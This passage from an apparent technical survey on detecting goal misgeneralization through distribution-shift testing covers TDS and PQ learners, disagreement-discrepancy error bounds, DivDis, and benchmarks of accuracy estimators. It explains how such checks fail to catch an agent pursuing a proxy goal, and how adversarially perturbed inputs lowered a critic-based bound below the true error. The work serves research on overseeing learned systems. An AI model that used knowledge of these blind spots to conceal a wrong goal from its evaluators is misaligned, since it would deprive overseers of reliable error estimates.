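$$\big|\,\text{err}_T(m)-\Pr_{x\sim T}[m(x)\neq\hat f(x)]\,\big|\le\epsilon.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 2% and the model and the second classifier disagree on 30% of target inputs, the model's error rate is between 28% and 32%. This improves on the disagreement estimate of Jiang and colleagues because the second classifier comes with a guarantee, so the two cannot share many mistakes. If the learner accepted, the mistakes of an agent with the wrong goal would show up in the disagreement rate.

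### How a learner decides

The obvious test is to check whether the source and target distributions are equal. This takes far too much data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, note that checking whether $n$ yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed requires a number of samples proportional to $2^{n/2}$, which for 100 features is about $10^{15}$. For continuous features no finite number is enough. They propose looking only for differences that some function in a limited class $\mathcal{F}$ can pick up:

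$$\text{dist}_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|.$$

The number of samples this requires grows only in proportion to the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

For a classifier $h$, the differences that matter are those that make it disagree more often with a function that might be the truth. Research on domain adaptation has long measured them with the discrepancy distance. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, writes it as

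$$\text{disc}_{h}(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\Big).$$

In the realizable setting, $\text{err}_T(h)\le\text{err}_S(h)+\text{disc}_h(S,T)$. This holds because the true labeling is one of the functions $f$, and the error of $h$ is its rate of disagreement with that labeling. From source to target, that rate can rise by at most the discrepancy.

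Estimating this quantity takes few samples but a lot of computation, because it requires searching the whole class for the worst $f$. Klivans and colleagues report that all known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces and decision trees. (The disagreement discrepancy, a related, more practical measure, replaces the exhaustive search with training.) A TDS learner doesn't need the exact value, so it can skip the search and run a faster test that only a safe target passes. It refuses whenever the test fails, even if the discrepancy is small.

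One such test compares moments. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2$, and its degree is the number of factors. The learner estimates all moments of the target up to degree $2k$ and refuses if any is far from its value on the source. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ to the labeled source data and uses the sign of $p$ as its classifier.

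To see why this is sound, suppose that for every $f$ in the class there are two polynomials of degree $k$ with

$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)\quad\text{for all }x,$$

and that the squared gap between them is small on average over the source. The squared difference of two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the gap is small on the target too. For the same reason, $p$ is about as close to $p_{\text{down}}$ on the target as it was on the source. And $f$ is trapped between the two polynomials everywhere, including on inputs that never came up in training, so $p$ must be close to $f$ on the target. What the learner knows about unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from the hypothesis class. The price is the number of moments. With 100 features there are about 4.6 million of degree 4 or less.

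Another test uses the disagreement region. The learner fits a classifier $\hat f$ to the source data and considers all functions in the class that differ from $\hat f$ on only a tiny share of source inputs. An input belongs to the region if two of these functions label it differently. With enough source data, the true labeling is very likely to be among these functions, in which case $\hat f$ can be wrong only inside the region. The learner refuses if more than $\epsilon/2$ of the target inputs fall there.

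This works well for halfspaces with a threshold of zero, because the source data quickly determine the direction of the boundary. It fails when the threshold is so extreme that almost every source input has the same label, because the labels then give little information about the direction. Klivans and colleagues show that the region test can need exponentially many samples in this case. Their algorithm for general halfspaces first checks how lopsided the labels are. If they are very lopsided, it uses moments to confirm that the rare label stays rare on the target.

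### A perfect proxy forces a refusal

Suppose again that the two features are aligned in all of the source and half of the target. Let the hypothesis class be halfspaces, which include both the intended labeling $f^*(x)=\text{sign}(x_1)$ and the proxy $g(x)=\text{sign}(x_2)$. The following argument relies only on the definition of soundness in Klivans and colleagues' paper, though the argument itself does not appear there.

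The two labelings agree on the whole source and disagree on every misaligned input. On each misaligned input, any classifier $h$ must be wrong according to one of them. Hence

$$\text{err}_{f^*}(h)+\text{err}_{g}(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\max\big(\text{err}_{f^*}(h),\,\text{err}_{g}(h)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac14.$$

Now run a sound learner with $\epsilon$ below 0.25. It receives the same data whichever labeling is correct, so it accepts equally often in both cases. Each time it accepts, its classifier breaks the error limit for at least one of the labelings. Soundness for $f^*$ allows this with probability at most $\delta$, and so does soundness for $g$. Therefore

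$$\Pr[\text{accept}]\le 2\delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 1%, the learner refuses at least 98% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any two functions in the class that agree on the source and disagree on a share $d$ of the target, provided that $\epsilon<d/2$. If the coin is displaced in 80% of the target levels in CoinRun, a sound learner must refuse unless the designers tolerate an error rate of at least 40%. Unlike a TDS learner, an estimator must always return a number, so every estimator had to be wrong by the same 40 points for one of the two goals.

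A small sample is enough to detect the shift. If both labels are equally common, the averages of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are the same on source and target. The product $x_1x_2$ equals $|x_1|$ on aligned inputs and $-|x_1|$ on misaligned ones, and $|x_1|$ averages 2, so the mean product falls from 2 to 0. With 100 target inputs, the standard error of that mean is about 0.2. Testing each feature separately would not reveal the shift, because only the relationship between the features has changed.

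The region test also rejects, because the disagreement region covers half of the target and none of the source. Every misaligned input lies in this region, since both $f^*$ and $g$ fit the source perfectly.

### Reading a refusal

A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the intended feature and classifies the whole target correctly. One with weights (0, 1) uses only the proxy and gets half of the target wrong. The moment test looks only at inputs, so it refuses in both cases. The discrepancy distance depends on the classifier, but it is 50% for both. A cleverer test would not distinguish them either, because the reason for refusing does not depend on what any model has learned. The designers can therefore learn from a refusal that the source labels do not determine the target labels, but not whether their agent has the wrong goal.

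A learner may also refuse when nothing is wrong. Suppose all target inputs are aligned, but $|x_1|$ ranges only from 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 3. These inputs all occur on the source too, so any classifier without source errors gets them right. The moment test still refuses, because the average of $x_1^2$ has dropped from about 4.3 to 2.3. This refusal is a fault of the moment test, since the region test would accept: functions that fit the source almost perfectly hardly ever disagree on these inputs.

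Other refusals are necessary, though they look just as needless. If every training level in CoinRun had a blue sky and every target level a gray one, a rule that goes to the coin under a blue sky and to the wall under a gray one would also fit the training data. If the hypothesis class includes this rule, the argument from the two-feature example applies, and a sound learner must refuse. We know the sky doesn't matter because we know what the designers want. To give the learner this knowledge, someone has to choose a class in which no function depends on the sky.

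Completeness gives little protection against needless refusals, because it applies only when the two distributions are exactly equal. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that earlier TDS algorithms could refuse over a minuscule shift. It gives the first learners that must accept whenever source and target are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This tolerance limits the error guarantee when a proxy fits the source perfectly. If 10% of target inputs are misaligned, the total variation distance is 10%, and the two labelings disagree on 10% of the target. A learner that must accept shifts of this size cannot guarantee an error rate below 5%, and the conflicts it lets through, even if few, can be the cases that matter.

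PQ learning accepts or rejects each input separately. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning a classifier $h$ together with a selector $s$, which marks the inputs that $h$ should answer. The selector may reject only a small share $\eta$ of source inputs, and only a small share of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified by $h$. In the two-feature example, a selector could accept every aligned input and reject every misaligned one. It would then reject nothing on the source and half of the target, and $h$ would make no errors on the accepted inputs. The refusal argument again limits what the selector can accept. If a share $a$ of the target is misaligned but accepted, $h$ is wrong on at least $a/2$ of the target under one of the two labelings.

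This is more useful than refusing the whole target. In CoinRun, the agent could play the levels where the coin is at the wall and leave the others to a person. The designers would also learn which levels to label. But the selector would hold back the agent just as often whether it pursues the coin or the wall.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues build the selector by repeated filtering. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average, over inputs that $h$ assigns to one class, is much larger on the target than on the source. It discards the target inputs on which that polynomial is extreme, and repeats until it finds no more such polynomials. If no function fits the source labels exactly, the bound on target errors includes the source error of the best functions in the class, divided by $\eta$. Suppose a function with 1% source error is the best fit both for the source and for the two distributions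 together, and the selector may reject 5% of source inputs ($\eta = 0.05$). The 1% then counts twice, and this part of the bound alone is 2% / 0.05, or 40%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because in some simple examples a source error of 1% forces either the error rate or the rejection rate to be on the order of 10%.

### What an acceptance guarantees

Real labels seldom follow any function in a class exactly. For this case, called agnostic, Klivans and colleagues let the error of an accepted classifier grow with

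$$\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal C}\big[\text{err}_S(f)+\text{err}_T(f)\big],$$

the smallest total error that any single function in the class achieves on source and target. Their moment test guarantees a target error of at most $32\lambda+\epsilon$, which is no guarantee at all once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3%. The slow method based on the discrepancy distance gives $2\lambda+\epsilon$. Stavropoulos takes as the current standard $\lambda+\text{opt}+\epsilon$, where opt is the lowest source error of any function in the class. Even that is loose. With no shift at all, $\lambda$ is twice opt, so if the best function errs on 10% of inputs, the learner only has to stay below about 30%.

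No algorithm can remove $\lambda$ from its error guarantee entirely. Klivans and colleagues show this in Theorem 2.13, again by comparing two situations that a learner cannot tell apart. In both, the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and a function $f$ labels the source. In the first, $f$ also labels the target, so $\lambda$ is 0. In the second, every target label is the opposite of what $f$ gives, so $\lambda$ is 1, because any classifier mislabels each input in either the source or the target. Completeness makes the learner accept in both situations. To be accurate in the first, it must output something close to $f$, which is wrong about almost every target input in the second. So its error guarantee cannot be much better than $\lambda$.

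The two-feature argument also rests on identical data, but its labelings disagree only about unfamiliar inputs. The change is visible, so completeness does not apply, and soundness requires the learner to refuse. In Theorem 2.13, the labelings disagree about familiar inputs. No change is visible, so the learner has to accept and makes errors as a result. Klivans and colleagues call their construction contrived, since the source data carry no useful information about the target.

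Reward misspecification is a less contrived example of the same problem. Suppose human evaluators approve persuasive but wrong answers on 10% of inputs, and the system receives the same kinds of input after training as during it. A TDS learner will almost certainly accept, but it certifies agreement with the objective used to label the training data, so its classifier will reproduce the evaluators' judgments, including their mistakes. On those 10% of inputs, every function disagrees with either the evaluators or the intended labels, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. Calculating $\lambda$ would require the intended labels, which nobody has collected.

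The choice of class also affects what we can conclude from an acceptance. Suppose the class in the two-feature example contains only $\text{sign}(x_1)$ and its opposite. The distribution of $x_1$ is the same on source and target, so a learner can safely accept and output the intended labeling. If the class instead contains only $\text{sign}(x_2)$ and its opposite, a learner can also accept, because the distribution of $x_2$ is unchanged too, but it outputs the proxy. Here $\lambda$ is 50%, because the proxy makes no errors on the source and is wrong on half of the target. A guarantee of $\lambda+\epsilon$ is then true but useless, and the learner can't detect this from the data. Refusal depends on having a class broad enough to contain both goals.

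Stavropoulos proposes measuring a classifier against every function that fits the source. His benchmark, the shift multiaccuracy error, is

$$\text{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\Big(\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\text{err}_S(f)\Big).$$

A low $\text{SMAE}(h)$ means that $h$ stays close, on the target, to every function with low source error. Computing it requires no target labels, and the target error is at most $\text{SMAE}(h)+\lambda$, without the extra opt term. With halfspaces as the class, both $f^*$ and $g$ score 50% in the two-feature example, since they disagree with each other on half of the target. A classifier that follows the features when they agree, and follows either one with equal probability when they conflict, scores 25%, the lowest possible value. Minimizing SMAE therefore hedges between the two goals and gives an error rate of 25% whichever is correct. An agent that hedged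 this way would sometimes go to the coin and sometimes to the wall.

### Which classes have efficient learners

The refusal argument applies to any sound learner, but it does not show whether any such learner finishes in reasonable time and also accepts when it should. The table lists results for inputs with $d$ features, all from Klivans and colleagues except the last row.

| Hypothesis class | Source inputs | Cost |
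|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold zero | Log-concave (single-peaked, like the Gaussian) | Time polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| Halfspaces with any threshold, realizable | Gaussian | Time $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Time $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Time $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |
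| Monotone functions | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | At least $2^{0.04d}$ samples |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least $2^{0.04d}$ samples |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded | Time polynomial in $d$, $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the labels |

A function is monotone if raising a feature never turns a yes into a no, and a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With 1,000 features, the lower bound for these classes is about a trillion samples. It applies when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are at most 0.1 and $d$ is large, even if the labels have no noise. Ordinary learning of the same classes, without a shift, takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ for a fixed accuracy, which is far less than exponential in $d$. Checking a classifier without labels can therefore be harder than learning it, whereas with labels one could check it on a fresh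 sample.

Bun and colleagues prove a related lower bound, and their argument helps explain the difficulty. They draw a large sample from the source and split it at random into two halves. If the class is rich enough, one of its functions will partly match the split, so a target consisting of only one half differs from the source in a way that matters. But a small sample from that half looks like fresh source data until an input repeats. As in the birthday problem, this takes about as many draws as the square root of the size of the half.

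Neural networks are also a rich class, and efficient learners for them need strong assumptions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning from classification to predicting real numbers. Its results cover networks whose activation functions are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For the fastest algorithms, the source inputs must be bounded, and polynomials of the features must rarely take values far above their average size. The weights must also be bounded. The target inputs can be anything, but the target labels must not be too large, and the paper proves that some such limit is necessary. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the target is at most $\text{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon$, where $\text{opt}$ and $\lambda$ are now also measured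 by root-mean-square error.

The refusal argument also applies here. With labels +1 and −1, the intended labeling and the proxy differ by 2 on half of the target, so the root-mean-square distance between them is about 1.41. Any output is therefore at least about 0.71 away from one of them, and a sound learner with $\epsilon$ below that has to refuse.

The running time grows steeply with the size of the network. For a general Lipschitz network of depth $t$ with $k$ neurons in its first hidden layer, it contains a factor of $2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$. For 100 neurons, depth 3 and an error of 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000 before constants. The algorithm fits polynomials using a kernel, which avoids listing all their terms, and the guarantee applies to the resulting predictor, not to a network trained by the usual methods. To draw any conclusion about an already trained network,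 one would have to compare its outputs with the predictor's on the target.

Most of these algorithms rely on knowing something about the source distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that this is necessary even for halfspaces, given a widely held belief about which problems are hard. They convert any TDS learner that works for all source distributions into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer every input. If it refuses, it has distinguished a batch of target inputs from a batch of source inputs, and replacing the batch one input at a time yields a weak test for single inputs. Repeating this divides the inputs into regions. The selector rejects regions that consist almost entirely of target inputs, and the TDS learner's classifier answers inputs in the regions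 where the learner accepts. PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (lists of alternative conditions), for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. The conversion shows that TDS learning of halfspaces is also at least that hard when it must work for all source distributions.

The same paper avoids this barrier by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before seeing the target. It describes these queries as covering inputs that can occur in training. In the two-feature example, the intended labeling and the proxy agree on all such inputs, so these queries would not prevent a refusal. A single query about a misaligned input would show which of the two is correct.

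All of these guarantees assume that inputs are drawn independently. CoinRun levels meet this condition, since they don't depend on what the agent does, but the screens within a level don't, because the agent's earlier moves determine what it sees next. An agent that runs past the coin soon reaches screens that a coin-seeking agent would never see.

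## Error bounds from a classifier trained to disagree

TDS learners come with guarantees but take far too long to run on networks of practical size, while estimators such as ATC run on any classifier but fail without warning. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive a conditional upper bound on an existing model's target error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the source and to disagree with it as often as possible on the target. If the critic still disagrees with the model on few target examples, the model's target error is probably low. The bound assumes that, from source to target, the model's disagreement with the intended labels increases no more than its disagreement with the critic.

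### From disagreement to a bound

Let $\epsilon_D(h,h')$ be the share of inputs from a distribution $D$ on which two classifiers give different answers. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

The error of a model $h$ is its rate of disagreement with the intended labeling $f^*$, so

$$\text{err}_T(h)=\text{err}_S(h)+\Delta(h,f^*).$$

This is exact, but nobody can compute the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $f^*$ with the critic $c$ and assume that $\Delta(h,f^*)\le\Delta(h,c)$. With $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs that the critic did not train on, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

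$$\text{err}_T(h)\le\widehat{\text{err}}_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,c)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the source, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 32% of the target. The first two terms of the bound then add up to 35%. The last term allows for sampling error. If $\delta$ is 1%, it adds 10.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs from each distribution and 3.4 points with 10,000.

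Training a critic is much faster than computing the discrepancy distance, but the critic may not find the worst function in the class. A poorly trained critic therefore makes the error bound too low, whereas a crude test only makes a TDS learner refuse needlessly.

The argument for the assumption is that the critic was trained to make the model look bad, whereas nobody chose the intended labeling for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg add that a worst-case labeling would give the model an accuracy of 0%, which hardly ever happens. They expect the true labeling to be fairly simple, so if every simple rule that fits the source data implies a low error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labeling.

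This argument is weaker for goal misgeneralization. A model that always follows a proxy disagrees with the intended labeling on every input where the two conflict. If the rest of the target data is familiar from the source, no critic can achieve a larger discrepancy than the intended labeling. The assumption then holds only with equality, and a critic that misses some of the conflicts produces a bound that is too low.

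### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumor slides. The target images could come from later years, other hospitals or other artistic styles, or show different varieties of the same kind of object. The critics were linear and used either the model's features (the values it computes before its final layer) or only its logits. The table gives the results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, with $\delta$ at 1%.

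| Method | Shifts where true error stayed within the prediction | Average gap from true error (points) | Average overestimate of accuracy, where there was one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | none |
| Critic on logits | 99% | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 76% | 8.3 | 7.2 |

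The bound almost always held, but it was loose, partly because some samples were small. A few shifts had as few as 68 target images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points. The comparison is a little unfair to ATC, which estimates the true error rather than an upper bound on it, so Rosenfeld and Garg also tested ATC with a safety margin learned from the other datasets. With a target of 95% coverage, ATC did not overestimate accuracy in 94% of cases, and its average gap was the same as that of the critic on logits. In the remaining cases, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points.

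One can sometimes use target labels to prove afterwards that the assumption held. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, this worked for 56% using features and 26% using logits. For the rest, it is undecided whether the assumption held. None of the datasets was built around a proxy that matches every source label, so the method's 99% success rate on them is little evidence of how it would do on such a dataset.

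The bound did worse on models trained by domain-adversarial methods, which penalize a network if its features reveal whether an input comes from the source or the target. With a critic on logits, the bound held for only 75% of these shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem. Any critic can be turned into a domain classifier by labeling inputs "source" where the critic agrees with the model and "target" where it disagrees, and this classifier's accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$. If a network's features don't distinguish source from target, $\Delta$ is therefore also small, whatever the network's true error.

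### What the critic can see

The same thing can happen without adversarial training. In case C of the two-feature example, the model uses only the spurious feature $x_2$, which matches the intended feature on all of the source but only half of the target.

A critic that can use both features can learn the rule $\text{sign}(x_1)$, which agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees on every misaligned input. Its discrepancy is 50%. No critic can do better. If a critic disagrees on a share $a$ of aligned inputs and a share $b$ of misaligned ones,

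$$\Delta=\frac{a+b}{2}-a=\frac{b-a}{2}\le\frac12.$$

The bound is therefore 50%, leaving out the sampling term, and this matches the true error.

Suppose the critic's only input is $x_2$. This feature is +1 and −1 equally often on both source and target, so any rule based on it disagrees with the model at the same rate on both. The discrepancy is therefore zero, and the bound is 0% even though the true error is 50%. Neither more data nor a nonlinear critic would help, because the input lacks the necessary information.

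The published method puts the critic in this position whenever the model has discarded the intended feature, because the critic works from the model's own representation, either its features or its logits. The main results use logits, the narrower of the two. If a hidden layer computes $x_1$ but the final layer gives it no weight, only a critic on features can still find the 50%. If no layer encodes $x_1$, neither critic can. The bound could fail in this way for a CoinRun agent whose network never learned to represent the coin.

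A critic on logits can underestimate the error even if the intended feature affects the output. In case B, where the weights are (1, 4), the model's score $z$ has a magnitude of at most 3 on misaligned inputs and at least 5 on aligned ones. A linear critic that takes only $z$ as input can move the threshold from 0 to 4, which changes the answer for misaligned inputs with a positive score. It can't also change the answer for those with a negative score without disagreeing with the model on the source. Its discrepancy is therefore 25%, half of the true error. Models with more classes give a critic more logits to use.

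Rosenfeld and Garg built a score to warn when a representation is too narrow. When they kept only a small part of the features, many bounds became invalid and the critic took longer to learn to agree with the model on the source, so they based the score on how long this takes. The score would probably not help in the two-feature example, because a critic that sees only $x_2$ can copy the model immediately.

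For comparison, consider a model that has learned the intended goal:

| Feature the model uses | Features the critic sees | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Both | 50% | 50% |
| Spurious | Spurious only | 0% | 50% |
| Intended | Both | 50% | 0% |
| Intended | Intended only | 0% | 0% |

The bound depends on the data given to the critic, and is the same for the right goal and the wrong one. A high bound is therefore as ambiguous as a refusal from a TDS learner, but more useful, because the critic is a concrete alternative to the model. Designers can look at the inputs on which the critic and the model disagree and decide which answer they want.

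### Problems in training the critic

A count of disagreements changes in jumps, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The critic has to minimize a smooth loss instead. On each target input, Rosenfeld and Garg compare the critic's logit $s_y$ for the model's answer $y$ with the average of its logits for the other $K-1$ classes:

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\Big)\Big).$$

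Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, minimizing this loss together with the usual agreement loss can fail to maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. A critic disagrees if any other class scores above $y$, but the loss depends on the average score of all the other classes, so raising just one of them reduces the loss only slightly. As a result, the critic can agree on inputs that are somewhat more common on the target than on the source, where disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. It does so when their source density is more than $K/(2K-2)$ of their target density, or about 56% with ten classes.

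Their replacement loss is $-\log(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer, so it doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Marchant and colleagues proved that minimizing this loss maximizes the discrepancy in the limit. With two classes the old and new losses are equivalent, so the two-feature results stand. The proof also doesn't directly concern inputs that never occur on the source, where a perfect proxy and the intended goal conflict. But a linear critic has to fit all inputs at once, so a bad loss on familiar inputs could still affect its answers on new ones.

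In a rerun of the original experiments, with 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. Larger discrepancies make the bound higher and therefore safer. On domain-adversarial models, the true error exceeded the bound 6 times with the new loss and 13 times with the old one. But when $\delta$ was small, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than the guarantee allows with both losses, and a higher bound can be too high to be useful. In separate experiments, the new bound was 100% for every target in CIFAR-100 (small photographs), OfficeHome (household and office objects) and iWildCam (wildlife cameras), where the actual error rates ranged from 25% to 62%.

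Marchant and colleagues also attacked the bound by making tiny changes to target images so that the model would be wrong and the critic would agree with it. On Entity-13, an object recognition dataset, changing half of the images raised the model's error from 46.5% to 69.7%. The new bound rose only from 44.2% to 47.0%, and it was already slightly too low before the attack. They ran each combination once and warn against reading much into single results, but across the datasets the bound fell further below the true error as the share of altered images grew. The new loss still led to the fewest violations. A narrow representation also produces a critic that shares the model's mistakes, even without an attack.

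Mishra and Liu address a different training problem: when an input occurs in both the source and the target, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the model on it. Their method weights each target input by a domain classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the target. With equally large samples in the two-feature example, misaligned inputs would have a weight of 1 and aligned inputs a weight of 1/3. They report tighter bounds that remained reliable. The weighting could help focus the critic's training on misaligned inputs, but it cannot supply a feature that the critic lacks.

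A critic can also be trained without using the model's representation. Marchant and colleagues tried their loss in Detectron, a test that classifies a shift as harmful if a critic disagrees with the model on the target much more than one would expect on source data. The critics were separate decision-tree models trained on heart-disease records. With only ten target patients, the new loss raised the test's AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). Critics of this kind do not automatically share the model's blind spots, but they are not guaranteed to learn the intended feature.

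### Training classifiers to rely on different features

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, look for different rules that fit the source before choosing one. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads, each of which has to fit the source labels. Training also makes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled target as close to statistically independent as possible. DivDis uses independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that gives the opposite of another head's answers on the target may rely on the same feature. In the two-feature example, $\text{sign}(x_1)$ and $\text{sign}(x_2)$ meet both requirements exactly, since they agree on the source and are independent on the target. Training the heads also changes the layers they share, so the network can learn a feature that it would not have learned in ordinary training. Rosenfeld and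 Garg's critic, by contrast, uses the model's existing features unchanged.

Lee and colleagues tested this on data with perfectly correlated features. In one dataset, all source images of waterbirds had water in the background and all source images of landbirds had land. The target data also included birds on the opposite background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using target labels to pick the better of the two networks raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, which suggests that ordinary training runs tend to learn the same proxy.

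In a second test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. The source data contained only zeros paired with cars and ones paired with trucks, and the photograph determined the intended label. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on mixed combinations, where the other methods did no better than guessing.

DivDis needs unlabeled data in which the spurious correlation breaks. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), which trains varied models in a different way, makes the same assumption and notes that otherwise nothing in the unlabeled data could contradict the correlation. Designers can therefore use DivDis to find a wrong goal before a shift only if they can collect or create inputs on which the goals conflict.

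A person still has to decide which head is right. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling the target inputs on which the heads differ most, and in the digit test one label was enough. A person can also compare heat maps of the image regions each head uses. One head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so someone who already knew that the photograph mattered could choose between them from a single source image. Someone also has to set the number of heads and the expected mix of labels. Even then, none of the heads may learn the right rule. On a standard dataset of celebrity faces, where the correlation was strong but not perfect, DivDis reached 55% accuracy on the worst group, while a method tuned with group labels reached 81%.

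The heads could also be used to evaluate an existing model. In the two-feature example, a model with weights (0, 1) disagrees with one head on 50% of the target and with the other on 0%. If one of the heads is right, the model's error rate on the target is either 50% or 0%.

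## Tests of estimators on models that use spurious features

In the two-feature example, ATC could count a classifier's errors only if the intended feature still affected its confidence. In tests on trained networks, confidence often stays high when a spurious feature misleads a model, and most estimators then do badly. In one study of image segmentation, however, an uncertainty score identified the images with the most mistakes.

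### New members of familiar categories

Garg and colleagues tested ATC by estimating a fixed network's accuracy on various target datasets, using the target labels only to check the estimates. Before estimating, they applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's logits by a constant to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy on the source data. The table gives each method's average absolute error in percentage points.

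| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

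Living-17 has 17 broad categories of living things, and Nonliving-26 has 26 categories of man-made objects. A network might learn the category "bear" from two species and then be tested on two others. ATC was the most accurate method in every row. Its error was about 1 to 5 points on many of the study's other image shifts, but rose to 11 and 18 points on new subtypes.

Labeled examples of other shifts only partly fixed the problem. Garg and colleagues corrected the difference of confidences using labeled images of familiar subtypes under various shifts. On new subtypes in Living-17, the correction reduced the method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC had a lower error of 10.2 points in the same comparison.

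Models fail in a similar way here, although nobody designed these datasets around a spurious feature. All the training subtypes of a category may share a feature that the new subtypes lack. A model can use that feature as a proxy for the category in training, but the proxy stops working on the new subtypes.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) reports that one network's accuracy on Living-17 fell from 89.2% on familiar subtypes to 56.8% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. Average confidence would therefore overestimate accuracy on the new subtypes by about 28 points, and difference of confidences would overestimate it by about 23. These errors are close to those that Garg and colleagues found with a different network.

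Su and colleagues also damaged images of familiar subtypes with blur, noise and other corruptions until accuracy fell by as much as it had on new subtypes. Confidence fell further on the corrupted images, by an average of 17.3 points across four datasets, compared with 9.9 on new subtypes. This may partly explain why estimators do well on corrupted images, though the study did not test any accuracy estimators.

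The network also had trouble recognizing new subtypes as new. With a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, it flagged only 12% to 16% of images of new subtypes on the three benchmarks made of ImageNet photographs, including Living-17 and Nonliving-26. A score based on the network's features did slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad categories learns to represent all the subtypes of a category alike, so a new subtype looks familiar. When they used a network pretrained on ImageNet's finer categories, its features separated new subtypes from familiar ones much better, but the network was still overconfident.

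### Ranking models by estimated accuracy

*ODP-Bench* compares ten estimators on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Some of the estimators give only a score that should rise with accuracy, so the researchers measured whether each method put the models in the right order. If $R(\hat s_i)$ is model $i$'s rank by estimated accuracy and $R(\text{acc}_i)$ its rank by true accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models is

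$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(\hat s_i)-R(\text{acc}_i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

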